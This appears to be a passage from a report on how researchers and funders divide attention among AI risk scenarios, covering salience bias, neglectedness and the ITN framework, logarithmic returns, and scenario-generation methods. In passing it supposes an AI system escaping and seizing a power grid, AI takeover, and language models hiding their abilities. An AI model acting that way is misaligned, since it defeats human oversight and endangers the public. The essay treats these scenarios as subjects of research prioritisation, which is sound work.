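In *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) give a mathematical reason to think about extreme outcomes more often than their probability alone would suggest. An ideal decision-maker would multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, but people have time to imagine only a few outcomes. If they imagine each one as often as it would happen, they will usually miss rare disasters.

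The simplest example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, where the player survives five times out of six and enjoys a small thrill. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 games to be 99.99% sure of refusing to play. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, they would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of thinking of it at least once.

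Lieder and colleagues show that a person with little time does better by imagining each outcome *o* with a frequency proportional to

*p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*)|,

where *p*(*o*) is the probability of the outcome and |*u*(*o*)| is the size of the gain or loss. One imagined game of Russian roulette is then enough, because it will almost certainly be a fatal one. The table applies the formula to an ordinary outcome and an extreme one that is 100 times as bad.

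| Outcome | Probability | Size of loss | Probability × loss | Share of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 49.7% |
| Extreme | 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 50.3% |

The extreme outcome fills about half the simulations, although its probability is only 1%. The formula is an approximation. The exact version uses each loss's distance from the average loss instead of its size, and when there are only two possible outcomes, it gives each exactly half the simulations.

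A researcher who spends half their time imagining AI takeover can consistently give it a 1% chance rather than 50%, because the method gives each simulation less weight the more extreme its outcome is. Out of 199 simulations, about 100 will be of the extreme outcome and 99 of the ordinary one. Dividing each simulation's weight by the size of its loss makes the 100 extreme ones count as 1 in total, while the 99 ordinary ones still count as 99. The extreme outcome then has 1% of the total weight, which matches the probability it started with.

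*Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo* (2018) proves that people who skip the correction and judge probability by these weighted frequencies will commit the conjunction fallacy whenever two events together seem far more extreme than either does alone. Suppose someone pictures an AI system's escape as a minor incident, with a 10% chance and a loss of 1. They picture an escape followed by the seizure of the power grid as a disaster, with a 1% chance and a loss of 100. Multiplying chance by loss gives 0.1 for the escape and 1 for the disaster. The disaster would come to mind ten times as often and so seem ten times as likely, although it can't happen without the escape.

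The correction is also rough when someone has imagined only a few outcomes. If a person has imagined only one future, in which AI takes over, the formula would give that future a probability of 100%. Lieder and colleagues tested for overestimation by asking people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. They kept the 78 participants who passed the attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated moving home by 52%. Murder is also much rarer than moving home, and that alone may explain part of the difference, as with the estimates of causes of death.

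Other evidence suggests that people can give rare disasters too little thought. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* describes an experiment in which people learned the odds from experience. They gave too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to rare ones, and the effect of rarity was considerably larger. They still underweighted outcomes that were both rare and extreme, but by less. Someone who keeps reminding colleagues of a rare catastrophe may therefore be correcting their tendency to underweight it.

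The defence is strongest for people who must decide quickly. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the theory, argues that the right amount of emphasis on extremes depends on how much time someone has. A driver has a second to react, but a forecaster with three months can write down the outcomes, estimate their probabilities and weight each outcome accordingly, and so has less need to rely on whatever comes to mind.

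The formula also does not favour sudden takeover over gradual disempowerment. Suppose a researcher gives takeover a 5% chance and gradual disempowerment 10%, considers both 100 times as bad as an ordinary future, and gives ordinary futures the remaining 85%. Multiplying probability by badness gives 5, 10 and 0.85, so takeover should fill 32% of the researcher's simulations, gradual disempowerment 63% and ordinary futures 5%. A colleague who swapped the first two probabilities should think about takeover twice as often as gradual disempowerment. Neither could use the formula to defend thinking about only one of the two scenarios.

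Lieder and colleagues recommend that someone choosing between two actions imagine only situations in which the actions would lead to very different results. A funder choosing between two grants should therefore think about a smaller disaster that one of the grants could prevent, and not about an AI takeover that neither could affect, however terrible it would be.

### Blameless specialists and a skewed community

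The arguments so far concern one person's attention, but a community can divide its effort badly even when each member chooses well. Gardiner gives the example of heart disease. A scientist who spends years on a form of it typical in men has done nothing wrong, because research requires specialisation. If many scientists do this and very few study the forms typical in women, the field has a serious gap that no individual created.

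Chance alone can leave a risk scenario unstudied. Suppose 100 researchers choose their topics independently, and each has a 99% chance of having good personal reasons to work on takeover rather than gradual disempowerment. The probability that all 100 choose takeover is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case nobody works on gradual disempowerment, even if they all think somebody should.

A group's attention can also be balanced even when one member's is skewed. Gardiner imagines six investors considering a farm. One of them, Wayne, keeps warning about heavy rain, which is rare there. He gives it too much thought, but without him the others might have ignored it, and the group as a whole may end up giving the risk about the right amount of attention. If he persuades them to spend several meetings on rain, the group's attention becomes as lopsided as his. Similarly, a forecaster who can't stop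 thinking about AI takeover could be useful in an institute full of labour economists, but add little in one where everyone else has the same preoccupation.

Philosophers of science, including Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens, have argued that a community can learn more when its members spread out over several approaches than when they all pursue the most promising one. They also argue that ambition can help, since a scientist who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded topic. So it would be a mistake to ask every researcher to divide their time in the ideal proportions. A hundred people who each spent a tenth of their week on gradual disempowerment would probably achieve less than ten who worked on it full time.

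Somebody still has to look at the overall pattern of attention. Gardiner points out that a group directs its attention through agendas, budgets and staff time. Particular people usually control these. She imagines a laboratory that studies women's heart disease only because the work brings prizes, and would drop the subject if the prizes stopped. The people who award the prizes have more influence over the field's attention than anyone in the laboratory. Funders, hiring managers and conference organisers have a comparable role in AI safety. Where nobody holds such a position, a field can be badly skewed without anyone being at fault.

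### Shell games and flinches

Jan Kulveit, lead author on the gradual disempowerment paper, has suggested a less innocent reason why his scenario is neglected. After a year and a half of conversations about it, he wrote that intelligent people who can discuss other AI risks avoid this one in consistent ways.

He calls one pattern of objections a "shell game". When he describes the threat to people's economic power, someone replies that the state will redistribute the money. When he turns to the state, they appeal to culture and democracy, and when he turns to culture, they return to the economy or the state. Each reply sounds reasonable but relies on an institution under the same pressure.

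Assessing this part of the charge doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 70% chance of protecting people's influence. If these protections are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.3³, or less than 3%. If they all fail together because AI makes people unnecessary to all three, the probability is 30%. An economist who is right about the economy can still be far too confident overall by assuming that the state is a separate safeguard. A critic who thinks the institutions are independent can answer Kulveit by explaining why a state would still need its citizens when the economy did not.

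The other pattern, the "flinch", is more psychological. Kulveit reports that people follow the argument about the economy and then turn to something more comfortable, such as whether machines will ever be better at giving massages. Some treat his scenario as a version of a story they already know, and others say future AI systems will solve the problem. He also suspects that careers and grants encourage familiar ways of thinking, although he says he isn't accusing individual researchers of bad choices. He presents all this as his own impression and ends by admitting he doesn't know what is going on.

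One reader who had judged the scenario unlikely from a short summary thought Kulveit was overcomplicating the matter. This reader said that people with a different model of the world will stop reading early, and that this will usually look like avoidance to the author. Another, who knew Kulveit's co-authors and much of the related work, had spent 20 to 30 minutes trying to understand the paper and still hadn't found it easy. Someone else objected that the introduction takes only ten minutes to read.

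One alignment researcher's reply supports both sides. They found the argument important and couldn't refute it. But they had many ideas about technical alignment and none about gradual disempowerment, and they noticed an impulse to dismiss the problem so that they could carry on with their own work. They also thought carrying on was the right decision, because the work was going well. An observer couldn't have told whether that good reason or the impulse to dismiss the problem kept them working on technical alignment.

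Saint-Croix's account of self-deception helps to define what would count as a flinch. She avoids examining a worn blanket of hers because she is fairly sure it has flaws and knows she would keep noticing them afterwards. She suggests that self-deception is often like this, in that people don't look because they suspect they would find something unwelcome. A researcher who stops reading because a summary seems implausible has no such suspicion, and so isn't deceiving themselves, though they may be mistaken.

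Saint-Croix also discusses the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror connects two pieces of testimony and shows that a witness could not have heard what he claimed. All twelve jurors already had both pieces. She thinks it would be harsh to call the others irrational before he makes the connection, but those who still resist it afterwards do seem irrational. Similarly, saying that the state will deal with gradual disempowerment is a fair first response, but a poor one from someone who has heard why the state might lose its reason to do so and offers no answer.

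A simple study could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would estimate the probability of each premise before learning which conclusion the premises support. The premises might be that AI will do most work, that governments will then become less responsive, and that no takeover will happen first. Researchers who disengage because of their models of the world should give at least one premise a low probability. Those who flinch from the conclusion should accept the premises, reject the conclusion and struggle to say why. Nobody appears to have run such a study, and the evidence so far consists of one person's recollections and a few readers' descriptions of themselves.

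### Four cases

Motives are hard to establish. It is easier to find out what a person knew, how much control they had, what their role required and how much effort it would have taken to check. The table applies these four criteria to four people who have all concentrated on takeover. It assumes that the community neglects gradual disempowerment. If takeover deserves the extra attention, the specialist's focus needs no excuse, but the other three could still have done their work badly.

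| Person | Knowledge | Control | Role | Cost of checking | At fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist who studies only takeover | Detailed, in one area | Over their own project | To do good work on one problem | High | No |
| A funder who has never compared the scenarios | Limited, but easy to extend | Over the division of effort | To divide it well | Low compared with the budget | Yes |
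| A forecaster who asks only about takeover | Aware of what the questions leave out | Over every question | To inform other people's decisions | A few more questions | Only if the results seem to cover AI risk as a whole |
| An advocate who chooses the frightening example | Aware that the example is unusual | Over what the audience hears first | To direct other people's attention | A sentence of context | Only if they expect it to mislead |

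A researcher who tests whether language models hide their abilities is not at fault for continuing that work instead of switching to gradual disempowerment. Reading the case for gradual disempowerment would take about an hour, but finding out whether they could contribute to research on it might take months, and their skills may be of little use there. Their responsibilities change if they join a grant panel or tell a journalist that slow scenarios don't matter. They would then be judging a question they haven't studied, and should either study it or say that they haven't.

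A funder may share all the specialist's beliefs, but the funder's job is to divide money among problems. Suppose a review of the alternatives costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of showing that $5 million would do twice as much good elsewhere. Moving the money would then be worth an extra $5 million of grants, so the expected gain from the review is $500,000, five times its cost. A funder who knows this and never orders a review is at fault, even if takeover turns out to deserve the whole budget. One who compares the options carefully and still gives takeover nine tenths of the money has met the standard.

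A forecaster might run a survey on AI catastrophe in which every question concerns takeover. Each answer may be an honest, well-supported estimate, but readers can't learn from the survey how takeover compares with other scenarios, and many will assume that the experts considered it the main danger. The forecaster is at fault if the title or summary encourages that assumption, since adding other scenarios or stating the survey's limits would have taken little effort. This criticism doesn't apply to a survey that is openly about takeover. A precise question about a gradual loss of influence is harder to write, but that is a better excuse for asking a rough question than for leaving the subject out.

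**The advocate** opens a talk to politicians with an example of an AI system releasing a virus, having considered and rejected one about tax revenue. Of the four, this person most deliberately influences what others attend to. The defence that people can't control what stands out to them doesn't apply, because the advocate is choosing what will stand out to an audience. Choosing the virus is not a fault in itself. It may be the best way to make people consider a rare outcome they would otherwise ignore, and whether a good cause justifies frightening people is a separate question. The advocate is at fault if they expect the audience to leave with a false belief, such as that the virus is the most likely way for things to go wrong, and say nothing to prevent it. The same standard applies to an advocate who warns of gradual disempowerment by showing the one country where wages have collapsed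 and lets the audience assume that the others are following.

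## Using neglectedness to decide where the next effort should go

A funder who compares takeover with the slower scenarios needs a way to turn that comparison into a decision about the next grant. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to help others, has a standard method called the **ITN framework**. It asks how important a problem is, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the three factors exact definitions:

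- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When someone multiplies the three ratios, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel. What remains is

good done / extra person or dollar,

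which is what the funder wants to know.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so solving 1% of it would do 10. Suppose also that a 1% increase in staff would solve another 0.05% of the problem. If 50 people already work on it, one more person is a 2% increase and does 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 unit of good. If 500 people already worked on it and the other two ratios were the same, one more person would be a 0.2% increase and would do 0.1 units of good.

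These quantities vary so much between problems that 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. A problem with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6 for neglectedness, one with 100 scores 8 and one with 10 scores 10. Adding the three scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. 80,000 Hours advises readers to use the totals only to compare problems, because the absolute figures are extremely rough.

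### Logarithmic returns

The three ratios multiply to the right answer for any problem, so the formula alone doesn't predict how useful more work will be, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out. Predicting that requires an assumption about returns, meaning how the total benefit changes as effort grows.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed that in a field with many different problems, the benefit tends to grow with the logarithm of the effort. If a field has received *x* units of effort, its benefit is

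*w* ln *x*, plus a constant,

where *w* is a weight that says how much the field matters. The value of a little more effort is the slope of this curve, which is

*w* / *x*.

The weight *w* combines importance and tractability, and 1/*x* is the neglectedness term. Every doubling of effort brings the same benefit (about 0.69*w*), but each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before.

One reason to expect this pattern is that nobody knows how hard most problems are. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) describes a problem that people solve completely once their total effort reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold lies between 10 and 10,000 years of one researcher's work, and each doubling of effort is equally likely to reach it. The range contains about ten doublings, so each has about a 10% chance of success. That is about a 1% chance per year of work when going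 from 10 years to 20, but only 0.002% per year when going from 5,000 to 10,000.

The history of research also offers some evidence for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew steadily while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. American drug approvals followed a similar pattern. Other explanations also fit these examples, and Cotton-Barratt presents logarithmic returns only as a good first approximation. He expects the approximation to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near the end, where they may be lower.

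### An example with three scenarios

Suppose a funder gives takeover a weight of 50, misuse 30 and gradual disempowerment 20. Each weight reflects how probable the scenario is, how bad it would be and how much progress is possible. Suppose also that the three scenarios currently receive 70, 27 and 3 units of effort. These numbers are invented, and real ones would have to come from counts like those described earlier.

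| Scenario | Weight | Current effort | Value of the next unit | Best share of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 50 | 70 | 50/70 = 0.71 | 50 |
| Misuse | 30 | 27 | 30/27 = 1.11 | 30 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20 | 3 | 20/3 = 6.67 | 20 |

The next unit of effort should go to gradual disempowerment, although the funder considers it the least important of the three scenarios. That unit would do about nine times as much good there as in work on takeover.

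The last column follows from the same formula. Moving effort to a scenario where the next unit adds more benefit raises the total. The total is highest when the next unit adds the same benefit in every scenario, which happens when each scenario's effort is proportional to its weight. These weights add up to 100, so the best division of 100 units gives each scenario as many units as its weight. Moving from the current division to that one would reduce the benefit from work on takeover by about 17 units and increase it by about 38 for gradual disempowerment and 3 for misuse.

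The funder could also leave current work alone and direct only new effort. The first 15 new units should go to gradual disempowerment, bringing its total to 18. The next unit there would then be worth 1.11, the same as for misuse. The next 25 should be split between the two, until misuse has 42 units and gradual disempowerment has 28. Takeover would get nothing new until those 40 units had gone elsewhere, but nobody working on it would have to stop. That matters because, as Duvenaud noted, people trained for one of these problems may have little to offer on another.

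### What a sceptic would have to believe

Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely, or that little can be done about it, would give it a lower weight. In the next table, the other weights stay the same.

| Weight of gradual disempowerment | Value of the next unit | New units before misuse becomes as good |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.67 | 15 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 |

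The sceptic should send the next unit of effort to misuse instead only if the weight is below about 3.3, a sixth of the original figure. A sceptic with a weight of 5 therefore agrees with a believer about where the next unit should go, though not about how many should follow it. Both could support a small first grant without settling who is right about the scenario.

Choosing takeover for the next unit of effort would require a much larger disagreement. Takeover receives about 23 times as much effort as gradual disempowerment, so its weight would have to be more than 23 times as large. A forecaster who thought the two scenarios equally bad and equally tractable could reach that ratio by giving takeover a 10% chance and gradual disempowerment a 0.3% chance.

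These thresholds assume logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt mentions Roland Wagner-Döbler's study of how many people make first-rate contributions to a field, which found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. If all three fields had square-root returns, the next unit would be worth *w*/(2√*x*), or 2.99 for takeover, 2.89 for misuse and 5.77 for gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment would still come first, but by a factor of about two. The sceptic could now choose takeover if they gave gradual disempowerment any weight below about 10. The best division of 100 units would be roughly 66 for takeover, 24 for misuse and 11 for gradual disempowerment. Because AI safety is a young field, a funder should check whether square-root returns would change their decision.

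### Correcting for salience

The formula applies in the same way whether takeover's 70 units are the result of vivid stories or a careful comparison of the evidence. Either way, someone has probably already taken up the easiest and most useful projects on takeover, and fewer people have looked for the equivalent projects on gradual disempowerment. A funder can therefore correct for excess salience without proving that anyone is biased, which would be hard and would offend people whose cooperation the funder may need.

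Salience can still distort the weights. Suppose vivid detail has led the funder to give takeover a weight of 50 when an accurate weight would be 25. The next unit of takeover work would then be worth 0.36 instead of 0.71, but gradual disempowerment would come first in either case. The mistake would change where the next unit went only if the funder gave takeover a weight of about 467, nearly 19 times the accurate figure. It would, however, greatly change the division of the whole budget, giving takeover half instead of a third.

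Underestimating the slow scenario is a greater danger. If the accurate weight for gradual disempowerment is 20 and the funder gives it 3 because it is hard to imagine how it would happen, the next unit of effort will go to misuse. Dividing by current effort can't correct a weight that is far too low, so the funder still needs the checks on probability and dread described earlier.

### When other funders know more

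Much of the debate about neglectedness has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum, in posts that are informal but often carefully reasoned. One of the best is *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, which sbehmer published in 2018.

In the post's thought experiment, all other funders share the reader's values and knowledge, and give wherever the next dollar does the most good. Money would then move between fields until the next dollar did equal good in all of them. A field with little funding would deserve little, and a field with none would be worse than the rest. Looking for neglected fields would therefore be useless or harmful.

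Real funders are not so well informed, but sbehmer argues that the more they know and the more their values resemble yours, the less you can infer from low funding. In the example, efforts of 70, 27 and 3 could reflect the considered judgement of people who weight the scenarios that way. The funder might reasonably trust that judgement as much as their own and average the two sets of weights. The averages are 60 for takeover, 28.5 for misuse and 11.5 for gradual disempowerment, so the next unit of effort is worth 0.86, 1.06 and 3.83 respectively.

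The order stays the same unless the funder defers completely. If the current division reflects everyone else's weights, they value the next unit at 1 in every field. Averaging that with the funder's own figures brings the figures closer together but keeps them in the same order. Deference does lower the best eventual share for gradual disempowerment, from 20 to 11.5.

The post advises looking for fields that are neglected for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do, such as a difference in values. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, so people who care about them should find many good opportunities that others have passed over. That applies to both takeover and gradual disempowerment, so it doesn't favour either. Vividness could be a reason for neglect that differs between them. A funder can use the formula without detecting a bias, but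 good evidence that other grant-makers respond to vividness would be a reason to defer to them less.

### Problems that nobody can solve

A field may be neglected because there is nothing useful to do in it. The mathematician Richard Hamming observed that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack those problems, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

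The framework includes tractability in the weight, so a hopeless problem has a weight near zero. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that such problems are rare. He assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to have the same chance, and he thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and people seldom find important problems like that. Most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the typical problem's tractability, in either direction.

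Kwa makes exceptions for problems that don't have logarithmic returns, may be physically impossible to solve, or have no plan for solving them. One reader replied that very neglected fields were likely to be exceptions. This reader had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a possible field for donors but couldn't recommend it because there were no organisations to fund.

Even if Kwa is right, his range is too wide to secure the conclusion about gradual disempowerment, because the scenario's weight needs to fall only sixfold, from 20 to 3.3, for the next unit of effort to go elsewhere. The objection therefore needs an answer specific to this scenario. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed ways to observe the problem, such as measuring the AI share of GDP, but it is less clear that there is a plan for stopping it, since knowing that people are losing influence doesn't give them a way to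 get it back. A funder could assess the measurement project separately and give it only the weight that better measurement deserves.

Working on a problem can also reveal whether it is tractable, which 80,000 Hours counts as an extra reason to explore new problems. Suppose a sceptic gives gradual disempowerment a weight of 3 by averaging a 10% chance that useful work is possible, with a weight of 30, and a 90% chance that it isn't, with a weight of 0. On this estimate alone, the next unit should go to misuse. But suppose one unit spent on gradual disempowerment would show whether useful work is possible, and the funder will have 20 more units to spend next year. If it is possible, spending those 20 units on it would bring about 37 more units of benefit than spending them elsewhere. A 10% chance of that is worth 3.7 units of benefit, much more than the funder loses by not spending the first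 unit on misuse. This calculation assumes that the first unit gives a clear answer, but a year's work on gradual disempowerment might not provide one.

### Fields that need a critical mass

The logarithm implies that the first people in a field achieve the most. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, came to doubt this after studying the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, on which almost nobody worked. Anyone starting there has to build basic knowledge, found an organisation staffed by beginners and persuade donors to care about a problem they have never heard of. By contrast, a donor to a suicide hotline can fund people who already know how to run one.

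Returns to added effort may rise before they fall. Donny Feng argues that most real fields follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and a plateau, and gives solar energy as an example. In politics, a campaign that wins 40% of the votes in a legislature may achieve no more than one that wins 10%. Kwa's essay calls logarithmic returns a default for people who know little about a problem, but a comment on it gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Doubling a $1 million budget would have made almost no difference, because even $2 million could not pay for distributing vaccines to billions of people, while doubling a $100 billion budget would have made a difference.

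80,000 Hours replies that whole problems normally have diminishing returns, although returns might increase at very small scales. Work on gradual disempowerment may be at such a scale, so the reply doesn't settle this case. If it is, the best choice depends on how much the funder can spend. Suppose work on gradual disempowerment has 3 units now, achieves nothing until it has 6, and has logarithmic returns from there.

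| New units available | Benefit if all go to gradual disempowerment | Benefit if all go to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 22.0 | 13.3 |

A donor with one unit should support misuse research, unless others will also give enough to get the new field past its starting costs. A foundation with 15 units should start the new field. Several small donors who each follow the formula separately could all make the wrong choice, even if they could do very well by acting together.

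William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder avoid assuming diminishing returns by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work changes the value of additional work. Leverage also covers constant and increasing returns, but a funder has to estimate the effect directly instead of dividing by a headcount.

A related objection concerns problems that yield nearly all their benefit at the end. *Against neglectedness* (2017) gives the examples of eliminating an infectious disease and making AI safe, if a nearly safe system could still cause a catastrophe. If everyone knows that such a project needs 1,000 years of work and will be completed, each year of work contributes equally, so a crowded field is no worse than an empty one. Logarithmic returns reappear when nobody knows how much work is needed, as in the example of the unknown threshold. This probably applies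 to takeover research, since researchers don't know how close they are to a solution.

### Effort that is hard to count

The answer depends heavily on the smallest number in the example, the 3 units of work on gradual disempowerment. If labour economists and political scientists already contribute the equivalent of another 15, the total is 18 and the next unit is worth 1.11, no more than the next unit of work on misuse.

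80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. For example, few people study ageing to prevent it, but much biomedical research helps answer the same questions. The organisation usually counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, then lowers the tractability score if others have already done much of the useful work. In the example, the funder could keep the effort at 3 and reduce the weight to a sixth, or keep the weight at 20 and raise the effort to 18. Either adjustment is fine, but making both would count the same economists against the field twice.

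A funder can also go wrong by giving a narrow field the importance of a broad one. Suppose takeover research consists of ten equal specialities, each with 7 units of effort. A researcher in one of them might divide takeover's full weight of 50 by the speciality's 7 units and conclude that the next unit is worth 7.14, more than in gradual disempowerment. But the speciality can deal with only part of the problem. If that part has a tenth of the weight, the next unit is worth 5/7, or 0.71, the same as for takeover research in general. Advocates of gradual disempowerment can make the same mistake if they count everything that could go wrong with the economy, culture and the state as part of the problem, but count only people who use the phrase "gradual disempowerment" as working on it.

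Empty fields cause a different problem. *Against neglectedness* points out that tractability is undefined where nobody has worked before, because any increase from zero is an infinite percentage. 80,000 Hours doesn't accept that a field is empty without a comprehensive search, and assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year.

The fairest comparison also counts the future effort each scenario will receive before it is too late to help. A scenario that unfolds over 40 years may attract many researchers later, who will do some of the work that a funder could pay for now. If gradual disempowerment will receive 30 units in time to be useful, whatever the funder does, the next unit is worth only 0.67. Takeover might come within a few years, which would leave less time for others to join. But it may also become too late to help with gradual disempowerment sooner than it seems,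 if people lose the power to reverse the process in its early stages.

### Counting the same advantage twice

In conversation, people often use "tractable" to mean that one more person could achieve a lot. If a grant-maker calls gradual disempowerment tractable because nobody has done the easy projects yet, and then adds points because it is neglected, the grant-maker has counted the easy projects twice. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the informal version of the framework can lead to this error.

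The exact definitions avoid counting a field's size twice by measuring tractability per percentage increase in resources, so size enters only through the neglectedness term. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025), an unfinished draft, argues that many published objections are aimed at the informal version. A good test is to ask what would happen if the number of people in *each* field doubled. For gradual disempowerment, that might mean three more researchers, and for takeover, 70 more.

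*Against neglectedness* objects that the exact version is empty. Because the middle terms cancel, the funder could replace them with any unrelated nonzero quantity and still get the right answer. The algebra is correct, but splitting the question up is useful only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. For neglectedness they usually are, because a funder can count researchers but can't observe how much good the next one will do. If the funder can compare two projects directly, the three factors may add nothing.

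The expert survey that ranked areas of AI research by importance times tractability left out neglectedness. Monitoring of AI agents would have received the same score whether ten people or a thousand already worked on it. If respondents judged tractability by the effect of a percentage increase in resources, the survey measured something like *w*, and a funder would still need to divide by the size of each field.

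### A reputation for neglect

Publishing a table like the one above could make it out of date. Suppose 40 funders with one unit each read it and all give to gradual disempowerment. The first 15 are right. After all 40 have given, gradual disempowerment has 43 units and its next unit is worth 0.47, less than takeover's 0.71. Misuse has received nothing, although it should have had 15 of the 40 units.

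Even with this overshoot, the funders achieve about 92% of the possible benefit. Their 40 units produce about 53 units of benefit, compared with 58 for the best division. The loss would be larger if gradual disempowerment deserved a weight of only 5. Funders can reduce the loss by announcing their grants early, and by aiming for a share of the total instead of all asking where the next unit should go.

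People can also keep calling a cause "neglected" after the facts have changed, partly because the label is almost always defensible. *Everything is neglected* argues that nearly every cause gets less than it should, so the label means little without a stated comparison. The essay suggests comparing a cause with the realistic alternatives for the same money.

A scenario's fame can also lead people to put too little effort into it. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) criticizes effective altruists for treating a cause's high profile as a sign that more effort would be wasted. Millions of people read about Coxon's resignation in September 2026, but reading about takeover doesn't prevent it, so those readers add nothing to *x*. The publicity might even have made some work on takeover more valuable, such as drafting laws while politicians were paying attention. That work would then get a higher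 weight, but only for as long as the attention lasted.

### Neglectedness in AI safety

People in AI safety use neglectedness to choose among approaches as well as among scenarios. The software company AE Studio calls its alignment research the "neglected approaches" programme. It reasons that the field's few researchers have explored only a few of the possible directions, so it tries unusual ideas that others have passed over. In one project, on self-other overlap, researchers train a language model to represent itself and others more similarly, hoping to make it less likely to deceive people.

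Most of this work would count towards takeover, the scenario with the most researchers, but a scenario with many researchers can still contain neglected approaches. Suppose one unusual approach deserves a weight of 1 out of takeover's 50 and receives 0.2 units of effort. The next unit of effort on it is worth 5, which is seven times the average for takeover research but less than the 6.67 for gradual disempowerment.

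But neglect is probably weaker evidence here than in a comparison of scenarios. sbehmer expects a lack of funding to reveal little beyond a lack of promise when people share goals and know a lot about one another's ideas, as alignment researchers mostly do. If 50 specialists have heard of an approach and none has taken it up, some of them may have found a flaw in it. Far fewer people have compared alignment research with research on states that no longer need taxpayers, so the current division of effort between those two reflects less expert judgement. AE Studio's approach is easiest to defend for ideas from outside the field, which alignment researchers may never have considered, and for small experiments that would expose a flaw with little effort.

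Judging by staff and spending, AI risk as a whole was still neglected in 2026 compared with the best-known global problems, but no longer compared with most other extreme risks, which have only tens of people each. The estimate of around 1,000 people working on alignment and control gives a score of 6 on the scale for staff. If each person cost $200,000 a year, total spending would be $200 million, for a score of about 5.4. *Against neglectedness* quotes a 2017 figure of about $8 billion a year for the US government's direct spending on climate change alone, which is 40 times as much.

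The score also leaves out most of what AI companies spend on making their products reliable, some of which reduces the risk of takeover. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets or governments will deal with a problem anyway. After the Hugging Face break-in, AI companies had a strong commercial reason to keep their agents under control, since customers and regulators would punish another attack. They don't lose customers when labour's share of national income falls, so they have little commercial reason to work on gradual disempowerment. Governments do care about jobs and tax revenue, and may pay for some of the relevant research under other names.

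Gradual disempowerment has no published headcount, but if between 10 and 100 people worked on it directly, it would score between 8 and 10 on neglectedness, making it 10 to 100 times as neglected as alignment and control. Someone who considers the two scenarios equally bad and equally tractable should prefer gradual disempowerment for the next researcher unless they think takeover is at least 10 times as likely, or 100 times if the field has only 10 people. Counting a few hundred economists as part of the field would remove most of that advantage. A funder could narrow the range with little effort by asking how many of those economists study what happens to people's political influence, and not only to their wages, when AI does most of the work.

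## Finding and forecasting the risks that make poor stories

Funders and forecasters can assess only the risks that somebody has described or asked about. A team that lists risks from memory will probably begin with those that make good stories. Foresight specialists and safety engineers have developed procedures that depend less on memory. A team can use them to generate scenarios, write out the neglected ones, choose measurements that would reveal a slow change, and decide what to ask forecasters.

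### Generating scenarios from a grid

One way to start is to list a few features in which scenarios differ, with possible values for each, and consider every combination. Suppose a team picks three features. The cause could be misuse, an accident or competition. The actor could be one company, one state or many organisations at once. The harm could take months, years or decades. That gives 27 combinations. An accident at one company that leads to disaster within months is close to the standard takeover story, and competition among many organisations over decades is close to gradual disempowerment. The team also has to consider the other 25, such as decades of small accidents that leave a state unable to govern.

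Foresight specialists call this morphological analysis. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how officials combined it with workshops for over 70 experts in 2023. They chose five major uncertainties about AI and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

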